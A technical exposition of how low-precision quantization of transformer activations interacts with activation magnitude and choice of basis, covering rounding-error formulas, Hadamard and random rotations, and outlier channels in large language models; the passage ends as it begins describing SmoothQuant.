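# Quantization and low-precision arithmetic as pressures on activation magnitude and basis

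## Activations, coordinates and number formats

Quantization rounds a neural network's numbers to a small set of levels, so that each number fits in 8 or 4 bits instead of the 16 or 32 commonly used in training. Its purpose is to reduce memory use and computation. Moving from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). However, rounding also introduces a small error into each number.

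Engineers round both a network's weights, the parameters learned in training and fixed afterwards, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Rounding acts on each activation separately, so the damage depends on how large the activations are and how the network distributes information among them. Hardware engineers and interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, both have reason to ask whether this damage penalizes large activations and whether networks change in response.

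### The residual stream and its rotations

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by an activation vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. Each position in the list is a coordinate. The same position considered across many tokens is usually called a channel.

An embedding table supplies the first vector for each token, and the layers then update it in turn. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab's course notes trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, an output matrix called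 the head turns the vector into predictions of the next token.

The blocks have no access to the stream except through matrices. One matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, reads from it, another, $W_{\text{out}}$, writes to it, and a nonlinear step $\sigma$ sits between them:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

This gives the stream an unusual freedom. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which changes a vector's coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles. One rotation of the plane, for instance, takes (5, 0) to (4, 3), and both have length 5. The transpose $Q^\top$ undoes the rotation. Suppose an engineer rotates the stream, so that $x$ becomes $Qx$, and also replaces $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The block now computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx$, which equals $W_{\text{in}}x$, so the nonlinear step receives exactly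 the numbers it received before. Its result leaves through $QW_{\text{out}}$ and arrives in the stream already rotated:

$$Qx + QF(x) = Q\,(x + F(x)).$$

The next block receives a rotated copy of its usual input, and the same cancellation occurs there. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that $\sigma$ need not be compatible with rotation, because it is never applied to the rotated vector. Because all the blocks add into one stream, the embeddings, every layer and the head must share the same $Q$. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization methods, stresses this coupling.

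Before each block, a transformer normalizes the vector. RMSNorm, the simpler method, divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on its length, so rotating the vector before or after this step gives the same result. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer built with RMSNorm computes the same function after any such rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others, so a rotation can change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues make rotation possible here too by folding the subtraction into the preceding matrices and the normalizer's learned per-channel multipliers into the following ones.

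In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the rotation on a 200-million-parameter transformer with an RMSNorm-type normalizer. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. In exact arithmetic, this would leave the test loss unchanged. The loss, originally about 3.02 nats, rose on average, but by far less than the difference between models trained from different random initializations.

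### Privileged bases

If any rotation of the residual stream works equally well, nothing in the function a transformer computes makes coordinate 600 more meaningful than a random direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the vocabulary for this. A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in activation space. A basis is privileged when something about the network makes its axes special and so encourages features to line up with them. The neurons inside an MLP have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately, so a rotation would change its result. Word embeddings and the residual stream are the paper's examples of spaces without a privileged basis.

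Other pressures can outweigh the incentive to align features with coordinate axes. Networks often represent more features than they have coordinates, so not every feature can have its own axis. Still, there is direct evidence that a nonlinear step creates an incentive to align. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) whose activation functions have special directions that the experimenter can rotate away from the coordinate axes. The learned representations aligned with these directions wherever they pointed.

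In trained transformers, a few outlier channels of the residual stream carry values many times larger than the rest. The architecture does not favor aligning features with the coordinate axes there, so a feature should point in an arbitrary direction and put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on a typical coordinate, or roughly 3% in the 200-million-parameter model, where $d = 1280$. Something in the model or its training must therefore distinguish the axes from other directions.

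Rounding is a plausible source of pressure on the basis, since its effect depends on the axes. If each coordinate is rounded to the nearest multiple of 5, the vector (5, 0) stays the same, but its rotated version (4, 3) becomes (5, 5), which is longer.

### Integer and floating-point formats

An integer format has evenly spaced levels. Signed 4-bit integers (INT4) offer the whole numbers from −7 to 7, once one drops the spare −8 to keep the range symmetric, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, do. Activations are rarely whole numbers of a convenient size, so the software divides them by a scale factor $s$, rounds, and multiplies by $s$ again to recover an approximate value:

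$$\hat{x}_i = s \cdot \text{round}(x_i/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{7}.$$

A shared scale is one value of $s$ used for a whole group of numbers. Here, the largest absolute value in the group determines it.

In a floating-point format, the spacing between representable numbers grows with their magnitude. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that sets its position within that size range. The common 4-bit version (FP4) has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Its levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives, so the gaps widen from 0.5 near zero to 2 at the top. FP4 also needs a shared scale, with 6 in place of 7 in the formula. The 16- and 32-bit floating-point formats used in ordinary training have the same structure but many more bits, so their relative errors are far smaller.

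A group of activations with values (4.2, 3.4, 1.4, −0.4) has a scale of 4.2/7 = 0.6 in INT4 and 4.2/6 = 0.7 in FP4.

| Activation | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 |
| 3.4 | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| −0.4 | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35 |

INT4 rounds each of the last three numbers with an error of 0.2. FP4 has smaller errors on the small numbers but a larger one on 3.4, which after scaling falls in the wide gap between 4 and 6 on the FP4 grid. If 4.2 is replaced by 42 and the other three numbers stay the same, the INT4 scale rises to 6, so 3.4 becomes 6 and the two smallest numbers become zero. FP4, with a scale of 7, rounds 3.4 to 3.5 but also rounds the two smallest to zero. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, treats this effect of a few extreme values on the precision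 of the rest as the main obstacle to 4-bit activations.

In practice, a quantization scale covers a whole tensor, one token's vector or a block of neighbouring coordinates (32 numbers in the MXFP4 format, 16 in Nvidia's NVFP4), so a large number shares its scale with other coordinates. Storing a full-precision scale for every number would undo the compression. A single scale per channel, reused for all tokens, would take little memory. It would also cope with outlier channels, as Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, but it would rule out the fast low-precision multiplication that made quantized activations attractive. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels, $\sum_m W_{nm}x_m$. If all the $x_m$ share one scale, it factors out of the sum, so the hardware can multiply and add integers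 and rescale once at the end. With per-channel scales, every term would need separate rescaling.

The other option is clipping, which uses a smaller scale and replaces every value beyond the top level with the top level. This gives ordinary values a finer grid but causes large errors in the extreme ones.

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, with little or no data and no retraining. Nagel and colleagues judge this sufficient in most cases to reach 8 bits with close to full accuracy. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, which takes more effort but is usually worthwhile at lower bit widths. Rounding a finished model can spoil its output, but only rounding during training could influence the activations that the model learns to produce.

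In quantization shorthand, W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and W16A16 is the usual unquantized baseline. W4A16 keeps activations in 16 bits, so they undergo no low-bit rounding. According to Jokar, the frontier of post-training quantization has moved from W8A8 through W4A16 to W4A4.

### The comparison with metabolic cost

The energy that neurons use to signal may shape how they encode information. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses, and each spike uses energy because the cell must afterwards pump ions back across its membrane. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, put spikes at about 20% of the brain's energy use. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that theoretical estimates attributed nearly half of neurons' energy use to spikes, but that measurements point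 to significantly less. Sparse coding, a family of models of sensory neurons, represents this energy use as a penalty on total activity. The models minimize reconstruction error plus a multiple of $\sum_i |a_i|$, where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$. This sum depends on the axes, so a feature of length 1 adds 1 to it when carried by one neuron, but 10 when spread evenly over 100 neurons with 0.1 on each. The penalty therefore favours features carried by few neurons. Does rounding error similarly penalize large activations in artificial networks, and so push features onto single coordinates?

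The analogy needs some care because a penalty on activity does not always select axes. The sum of squares $\sum_i a_i^2$ is the squared length of the activation vector, which rotation does not change. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that penalizing this sum does select axes in linear codes with fixed total variance and nonnegative activities. Suppose two independent factors each range from $-a$ to $a$. A neuron that carries 0.8 of one minus 0.6 of the other can reach $-1.4a$, so it needs a constant baseline of $1.4a$ to stay nonnegative. A neuron that carries a single factor at full strength needs a baseline of only $a$. Baselines add to the sum of squares, and the code that minimizes it gives each neuron at most one factor. In their simulations, the factors stayed mixed when any of the constraints was missing, and a sparsity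 penalty did not separate them. Activations in the residual stream can be negative, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Noise may be a closer precedent for quantization than energy is. Bricken and colleagues got sparse activity in a small network without an activity penalty when they added random noise to its training images. Rounding error resembles noise in some respects. But their mechanism relies on neurons that output zero for any negative input, so a neuron whose input is well below zero blocks the noise. The residual stream has no such threshold.

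The question also combines three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The first is that large activations increase rounding error, which can be true even of a model trained without any 4-bit arithmetic. The second is that training responds to this error, for instance by shrinking the largest activations. This requires rounding during training that is coarse enough to affect the loss, and the effect must reach the weight updates. The third is that the response favours or disfavours particular axes. This does not follow from the second, because a network could shrink all its activations in proportion without changing the direction of any feature.

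If rounding affects how features align with the coordinate axes, it is unclear whether it pushes them toward the axes or away. Sparse coding pulls features toward the axes by penalizing the sum of the activities. A shared quantization scale depends instead on the largest activity, which a strong feature raises more when it sits on a single coordinate than when it is spread over a hundred. Rounding could therefore push features away from the axes.

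## How rounding error depends on activation size and choice of coordinates

When a group of activations shares one scale, the largest activation determines how coarsely the quantizer rounds the others. For integer formats, a short calculation gives the size of the rounding error.

### The error of an integer quantizer

Let $m$ be the largest absolute value in a group of $d$ activations. A signed $b$-bit format has $2^{b-1}-1$ levels on each side of zero, so the scale factor, which is also the step from one level to the next, is

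$$s = \frac{m}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

Rounding to the nearest level moves an activation by at most $s/2$. If the activation is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, its error $e$ is uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, and the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{s}\int_{-s/2}^{s/2} e^2\,de = \frac{s^2}{12}.$$

Summing over all $d$ coordinates gives the expected squared error of the whole vector:

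$$E \approx \frac{d\,m^2}{12\,(2^{b-1}-1)^2}.$$

*High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) explains that this approximation is reasonable only when the step is small compared with typical activations and the activations do not sit in special positions relative to the levels. The activation completely determines the error in ordinary rounding. Adding a known random offset before rounding and subtracting it afterwards, which is called dither, makes the uniform model exact. Ordinary rounding still seems to follow the model fairly well, even at 4 bits. *Contraction-Gauge Preconditioning for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (Sao, Miniskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that a dither model predicts with those of ordinary rounding for twelve matrix products in a small image classifier, and found a median rank correlation of 0.94 at 8 bits and 0.92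 at 4 bits.

The squared error averages $s^2/12$ but is uneven across coordinates. The step size $s$ is chosen to put the largest activation a whole number of steps from zero. The quantizer therefore stores that activation exactly, and the error falls on the other coordinates. If the largest magnitude $m$ doubles while the other coordinates stay the same, their typical error doubles too.

Scaling the whole vector has a different effect. If every activation doubles, the step doubles as well, each activation rounds to the same integer as before, and the error stays the same fraction of the vector. A network therefore cannot reduce its relative rounding error by shrinking all its activations in proportion. What matters is the size of the peak compared with the rest of the group, which the crest factor $c$ measures:

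$$\frac{E}{\lVert x\rVert^2} \approx \frac{c^2}{12\,(2^{b-1}-1)^2}, \qquad c = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d}}.$$

The denominator of $c$ is the group's root mean square. The crest factor is 1 when all activations have the same absolute value, and it reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{d}$ when only one activation is nonzero.

Engineers usually express the inverse ratio, signal power divided by noise power, in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Jokar shows that each doubling of the crest factor lowers this ratio by 6 dB at any bit width. For a perfectly flat group, the ratio is about 53 dB in 8-bit integers and 28 dB in INT4. A crest factor of 8 lowers both by 18 dB, leaving 35 dB in 8-bit integers and 10 dB in INT4, where the noise power is a tenth of the signal power.

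Kurtosis, which researchers often use instead to describe outliers, does not reliably predict this error. It measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. Jokar compares a group of one 3 and seven 4s with a group of seven 0s and one 1. Both have a kurtosis of about 6.1, because in each group one value in eight differs from the rest. But their crest factors are 1.03 and 2.83, close to the two ends of the possible range for eight numbers.

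### A worked example

Suppose an INT4 quantizer receives the vector $x = (14,\ 0.9,\ 0.9,\ -0.9)$. The step is $14/7 = 2$. Each small entry is 0.45 steps from zero and rounds to zero, so the quantizer returns $(14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The squared error is $3 \times 0.9^2 = 2.43$.

A Hadamard transform is a rotation whose matrix entries all have the same absolute size. In four dimensions, one such matrix is

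$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each new coordinate is half of a sum in which some of the old coordinates change sign. The 14 therefore contributes 7 to every new coordinate, and the small entries shift these values slightly:

$$Hx = (7.45,\ 7.45,\ 7.45,\ 5.65).$$

The step falls to 7.45/7, or about 1.06. The quantizer stores the first three coordinates exactly and rounds 5.65 to 5 steps, or 5.32, so the squared error is now about 0.11. This matrix is its own inverse, so applying it again recovers approximately (13.84, 1.06, 1.06, −1.06). The largest entry is slightly off, but the small entries keep the right signs and roughly the right size.

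The 22-fold improvement is larger than one should expect in general. The formula for $E$ predicts a factor of $(14/7.45)^2$, or about 3.5. The example does better because 0.9 lies almost midway between the levels 0 and 2, where rounding is least accurate, and because three of the four rotated coordinates tie for the maximum and have no error.

A large entry causes no rounding error when all the other entries are zero. INT4 represents both (14, 0, 0, 0) and its Hadamard transform, (7, 7, 7, 7), exactly. The formula fails here because zero is always a quantization level. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy give vectors with a single nonzero entry as the worst case for integer formats, but they treat the error as random noise, and ordinary rounding adds no noise to a zero.

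The error stops growing once all the small entries have been rounded to zero. If the 14 in the example becomes 1,400, the squared error is still 2.43, and it falls as a fraction of the vector's squared length. Measurements that compare noise with the whole signal can therefore make a vector with an enormous outlier look easy to round. *Dissecting Quantization Error* (Federici, van Breugel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the language model Llama 3.2 1B. One layer had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the paper's theory predicted because an extreme activation at the beginning-of-text token dominated the calculation.

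### Penalties on activity and on peaks

The rotation in the worked example lowers the largest value and the rounding error, but it raises total activity. Rounding error therefore differs from the energy-like penalties of sparse coding, which increase with total activity.

| | Original vector | After the Hadamard transform |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (14, 0.9, 0.9, −0.9) | (7.45, 7.45, 7.45, 5.65) |
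| Sum of absolute values | 16.7 | 28.0 |
| Sum of squares | 198.4 | 198.4 |
| Largest absolute value | 14 | 7.45 |
| Crest factor | 1.99 | 1.06 |
| INT4 squared error | 2.43 | 0.11 |

The same opposition holds for vectors of length 1 in any number of dimensions $d$. The sum of absolute values rises from a minimum of 1, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to a maximum of $\sqrt{d}$, when all coordinates have the same magnitude, while the largest absolute value falls from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

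Penalties on the sum and on the maximum also differ in how they affect small coordinates. Raising the three small entries of the example to 14 more than triples the sum of absolute values but eliminates the rounding error. A network could therefore lower its relative error by increasing small activations as well as by reducing large ones.

Rounding does not always work against features that line up with coordinates. Suppose a group represents four features, all active on every input, each with a value of 7 or −7. If each feature has its own coordinate, every vector is flat, and INT4 stores it exactly. The Hadamard transform would turn (7, 7, 7, 7) into (14, 0, 0, 0), creating a peak, so the coordinate axes are the better basis here. The argument against alignment applies to features that are occasionally much stronger than the rest of the group. Outlier channels fit this description, and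 so can a feature that is usually absent and moderate when present.

### How scales, bits and formats change the best basis

The advantage of flat vectors depends on the quantizer. Consider two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances of 16 and 1, and an average budget of 4 bits each. A 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 8.5. Assume the quantizer sets each step in proportion to a standard deviation, and each additional bit halves the step. The total errors below are in units where a coordinate of variance 1 has an error of 1 at 4 bits.

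| Quantizer | Original axes | After 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, 4 bits each | 16 + 16 = 32 | 8.5 + 8.5 = 17 |
| Separate scales, 4 bits each | 16 + 1 = 17 | 8.5 + 8.5 = 17 |
| Separate scales, bits chosen freely | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8.5 + 8.5 = 17 |

With a shared scale, the coordinate of variance 1 has to use a step size suited to the coordinate with larger variance, and rotation nearly halves the error. With separate scales, the total error is proportional to the sum of the variances, which rotation doesn't change, so the two bases give the same error. This equality relies on the data being Gaussian, because a rotated Gaussian is still Gaussian along every axis and the same constant relates its variance to its error. For other distributions, rotation can change the shape of each coordinate's distribution, and with it the constant.

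In the last row, the quantizer gives 5 bits to the coordinate with variance 16 and 3 bits to the other, which equalizes their errors. Under the best allocation, the total error is proportional to the geometric mean of the variances, which is $\sqrt{16 \times 1} = 4$ on the original axes and 8.5 after rotation. The Karhunen–Loève transform minimizes this mean by aligning the coordinates with the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, which makes the variances as unequal as possible.

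This is the theory behind image and sound compression. *Towards Optimality in Transform Coding* (2012) credits Huang and Schultheiss with proving that the transform is optimal for Gaussian data when many bits are available. It credits Goyal, Zhuang and Vetterli with removing the many-bits requirement under an assumption about how the quantizers scale. The result can fail for non-Gaussian data. *Matched Generators for the Karhunen–Loève Transform* (2026) cites a theorem by Effros, Feng and Zeger in which a different rotation achieves a strictly lower bit rate at the same error.

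In *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, Li (2026) studied whether rotation can make up for the lack of separate steps when weights are quantized with GPTQ, a method that rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts later columns to compensate for earlier errors. If the variance of a layer's inputs is 10,000 times as large in one direction as in another, a common step can require 4.3 more bits per weight in the worst case than giving every column its own step. A random rotation reduces this only to 2.6 extra bits. Real layers were far from the worst case, with a median of 0.04 extra bit after rotation across 96 matrices of input statistics from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. These results assume fine grids and variable-length codes, and Li warns against reading them as statements about INT4.

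Floating-point formats weaken the argument for flat vectors in another way. Within the range of the format, the error on each number is roughly a fixed fraction of that number. The squared errors then add up to a fixed fraction of the vector's squared length, which is the same in every rotated basis, and a large activation does no harm to its neighbours. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy show that, in the product of an activation vector $x$ and a weight vector $y$, the expected squared error instead depends on

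$$\sum_i x_i^2\,y_i^2.$$

This sum is large when activations and weights are large on the same coordinates. If they are large on different coordinates, a rotation can mix those coordinates and increase the error.

FP4 has too narrow a range to follow this ideal closely. Its smallest nonzero level is 1/12 of its largest, so a large enough peak still causes the other values to round to zero. The threshold is lower than in INT4, though, at 1/24 of the peak instead of 1/14. This is enough to reverse the result in the worked example. FP4 stores each 0.9 as 1.17, for a total squared error of 0.21, while after the Hadamard transform it rounds 5.65 to 4.97, for an error of 0.47. One small vector is weak evidence about models, but measured gains from rotation also tend to be smaller in FP4 than in INT4.

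### The Great Inversion

Classical compression theory recommends concentrating a signal on a few coordinates, and engineers who quantize language models try to flatten it. Jokar calls this reversal the Great Inversion and expresses it as a theorem about two simplified measures of error. Let $v_k$ be the energy of coordinate $k$, meaning its squared value, and let the coordinates fall into groups that each share one scale. The two measures are

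$$D_{\text{flexible}} \propto \Big(\prod_k v_k\Big)^{1/d}, \qquad D_{\text{shared}} \propto \sum_{\text{groups } g}\ \max_{k \in g} v_k.$$

The geometric mean on the left is the error with freely chosen bits, and the right-hand side follows from the $m^2$ in the integer error formula. If a group's energies shift from (5, 3) to (7, 1), their geometric mean falls from 3.9 to 2.6 and their maximum rises from 5 to 7. The theorem generalizes this to any shift of energy from a weaker coordinate to a stronger one in the same group. Such a shift always lowers the left-hand measure, as long as all energies stay above zero. It never lowers the right-hand measure, and raises it whenever the group's maximum grows. For a fixed total energy, the right-hand measure is lowest when the energies within each group are equal.

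Jokar acknowledges that both halves of the argument were already known; the contribution is to compare them on one scale. The theorem assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, as in INT4 but not FP4, and that the largest value in each group sets that group's scale, without clipping. It also assumes that the error behaves like uniform noise, which is only approximately true at 4 bits, and that the total energy stays fixed. The theorem therefore covers rotations but not a change that simply makes an outlier smaller.

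Rounding error also depends on how energy is distributed between groups. Suppose each group of two coordinates shares a scale set by its larger value, so that the error is proportional to the sum of the groups' largest energies. For energies (4, 1, 3, 1), that sum is 4 + 3 = 7. Swapping the middle two coordinates gives (4, 3, 1, 1) and lowers the sum to 4 + 1 = 5. The values are the same, but the two large ones now share a scale, so the small ones get a finer grid. When a network's number format divides activations into blocks, gathering outliers in the same block would therefore reduce rounding error without moving any feature off its axis.

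The Karhunen–Loève transform minimizes both measures if the variances along the principal directions are equal within every group. Jokar considers this a special case that typical data would not satisfy. The theorem does not establish whether a given transform can reach the ideal energies, or whether lowering either measure makes a language model more accurate. It is best read as describing the direction of the pressure from rounding.

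### How far a random rotation can flatten a vector

No one has to know where the peaks are to reduce them. A random rotation spreads each original coordinate over all the new ones, so every new coordinate becomes a sum of many small contributions with random signs. Such sums behave much like Gaussian variables. The largest of $d$ Gaussian variables exceeds their typical size only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$, whereas the crest factor of the original vector can be as high as $\sqrt{d}$. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy prove that, for any starting vector with at least 27 coordinates, the expected square of the crest factor after a uniformly random rotation is at most

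$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] \le 2\ln d.$$

With 4,096 coordinates, the crest factor can be 64 before rotation and is typically no more than about 4 afterwards. QuaRot, a method for rotating trained language models before quantizing them, uses this effect.

In practice, engineers flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and then apply a Hadamard transform, which takes on the order of $d \log d$ additions instead of a full matrix multiplication. Jokar derives a similar bound for this faster version. The random signs are necessary because a fixed Hadamard transform turns some flat vectors, such as (7, 7, 7, 7), into single peaks. A random orthogonal matrix doesn't help if it only reorders coordinates and flips their signs, because that leaves the crest factor unchanged.

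Small groups have less to gain from rotation because their crest factor is already limited, to at most 5.7 for a group of 32. For a group that starts at its maximum crest factor, Jokar estimates that rotation gains at least 1.0 bit of precision in expectation with 32 coordinates and 1.8 bits with 128, provided that it leaves the group with a proportional share of the vector's energy. Block formats that share a scale among 16 or 32 numbers therefore remove much of the pressure on outliers before any change of basis.

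An alternative is to tailor the rotation to the data. In *SpectrumQuant*, Haldar, Patra and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the $2 \times 2$ Hadamard transform, which takes data stretched along an angle $\varphi$ from the first axis to an angle of $45^\circ - \varphi$. Data stretched along the axis ends up on the diagonal, where both coordinates have the same variance, but data stretched along the diagonal ends up on the axis, the worst position for a shared scale. Haldar and colleagues therefore first rotate to the principal directions, a transform classically used to concentrate energy, and then apply a Hadamard transform to spread it. They prove that this equalizes the variances of all coordinates for any covariance matrix.

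Coordinates can have equal variances even when the individual vectors are not flat. A data set that alternates between (14, 0) and (0, 14) has equal variances on both coordinates, yet every vector has the highest possible crest factor. If each token has its own scale, the token's peak determines its error. Jokar calculated the rounding error after a randomized Hadamard transform for one layer of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, using groups of 128 coordinates. The error was 2.6 times that of perfectly flat groups when calculated from average energies, but 8.0 times when calculated token by token.

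A random rotation thus produces typical vectors, whose coordinates differ in absolute value. If a vector's coordinates all have the same absolute value, its crest factor is 1, and a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions would raise it to about 4. A network that minimized rounding error would therefore do better with axes that spread its activations unusually evenly than with random ones. Such axes would be as privileged as those that carry outliers, although a search for high peaks would not find them.

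### Concentration and alignment

The error discussed so far is in the activation vector itself, but the rest of the network receives that error after multiplication by a weight matrix $W$. Sao and colleagues stress that the two errors can differ, because an outlier sets the quantization step for its group, while the weights that multiply each coordinate determine how much an error there affects the output. Federici and colleagues separate these influences by comparing the power of the correct output $Wx$ with the power of the error.

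If the rounding errors are independent and have variance $s^2/12$ on each coordinate, the error in the output has an expected squared length of

$$\frac{s^2}{12}\,\lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Dividing the signal by this noise gives a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx 12\,(2^b-1)^2 \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[r(x)^2]}}_{\text{concentration}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx\rVert^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

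The first term contains only the number of bits $b$. In the second, $r(x)$ is the width of the quantizer's range, which is $2m$ for a range symmetric around zero. (Federici and colleagues count $2^b-1$ steps across this width, one more than in a symmetric format that leaves one level unused.) For a single vector, their concentration equals $d/(4c^2)$, so it contains the same information as the crest factor. It is lowest, at 1/4, when only one coordinate is nonzero. High concentration here means that the values lie in a narrow range compared with the vector's norm, so a transform that spreads energy evenly across the coordinates raises the concentration.

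Alignment measures whether the activations point in the directions that the weights amplify. If a matrix has the single row (1, 0), the vector (5, 0) passes through at full strength and has an alignment of 1. The vector (3, 4) has the same length, but only its first coordinate passes through, and its alignment is 9/25 = 0.36. For a given quantization step, the rounding noise in the output is the same in both cases, so it is larger relative to the weaker signal.

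A rotation cannot change the alignment term because, with the usual compensating change in the weights, it leaves the output $Wx$ and the lengths of $x$ and $W$ unchanged. The choice of orthogonal basis therefore affects the error only through concentration. Improving alignment requires a transform that stretches some directions of the activations and shrinks others, with the opposite change in the weights. Federici and colleagues derive the best such transform from the covariance of the activations and the corresponding matrix for the weights. They then apply a Hadamard transform, which improves concentration without changing alignment.

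The decomposition assumes evenly spaced levels, little clipping and uncorrelated errors. It matched the measured signal-to-noise ratio of the vast majority of layers between 5 and 50 dB in the Llama and Qwen models that Federici and colleagues tested. Most activations had a poorer concentration than a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Hadamard transform brought them close to the Gaussian value. The transform improved concentration by more than 10 dB in the Qwen3 8B matrix that returns the MLP's result to the residual stream. Alignment in such matrices could improve by about another 10 dB, which Federici and colleagues compare to adding roughly two bits to both weights and activations.

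A network that trains with rounding could improve alignment too, by strengthening its activations in the directions that its weights read.

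## Outlier channels in trained models and their effect on int8 and int4 inference

Transformers trained in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic develop much larger activations on a few coordinates than on the rest. These outliers became a practical problem around 2022, when engineers tried to round the activations of language models with billions of parameters to 8-bit integers (INT8) and the largest models stopped working.

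### Outliers in early large models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, searched for outlier channels in language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from three different training codebases, so a software bug was an unlikely explanation for the outliers. They counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose the magnitude threshold of 6 because rounding stopped hurting the models once channels with larger values were handled separately. They chose the other two thresholds so that their smallest model had exactly one outlier channel.

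Outliers spread as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. The transition looks sudden when plotted against model size but gradual when plotted against perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better).

Smaller models also have outliers if these are defined relative to the rest of the layer. Nrusimha and colleagues called a channel an outlier if its average absolute value was more than six times the average over all of a layer's inputs. In a 1-billion-parameter model, such channels appeared early in training and multiplied quickly, then their share fell to a plateau. They were most common in the inputs of matrices that read from the residual stream. The public models Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B showed the same pattern, although OLMo's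 outliers took longer to develop.

Nrusimha and colleagues found that outlier channels had averages far from zero, whereas an ordinary channel they examined was roughly Gaussian and centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues likewise found that almost every outlier channel was either always positive or always negative. Much of an outlier channel's value is therefore a constant offset, which carries little information about any particular token. This matters for basis alignment because a large value on one coordinate need not represent a meaningful feature of the text.

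Trained models depend heavily on their outlier channels. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000% and cut the average top attention weight from about 40% to about 20%. Setting seven random channels to zero raised perplexity by only 0.1%. These results don't show that the outlier channels carry much information, since removing a constant that every layer relies on could do the same damage.

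The *LLM.int8()* method keeps these channels out of the 8-bit calculation. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels, so the method can split it into two parts. It uses 16 bits for the few channels that contain a value above 6 and 8 bits for the other 99.9%, then adds the results. The table gives perplexities on web text.

| Parameters | 32-bit | INT8, one scale per tensor | INT8, scales per token and output | INT8 with 16-bit outliers |
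|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

Without the split, the 13-billion-parameter model performs worse than the one half its size. The split eliminates the loss of accuracy. The smallest model also loses a lot of accuracy under plain rounding, so the loss does not simply increase with model size.

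### Moving the range into the weights

Splitting the multiplication slows inference. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured 237 milliseconds for a batch on the language model OPT-13B with the split, compared with 153 milliseconds in plain 16-bit arithmetic. They wanted a method that used 8-bit integers for the whole multiplication.

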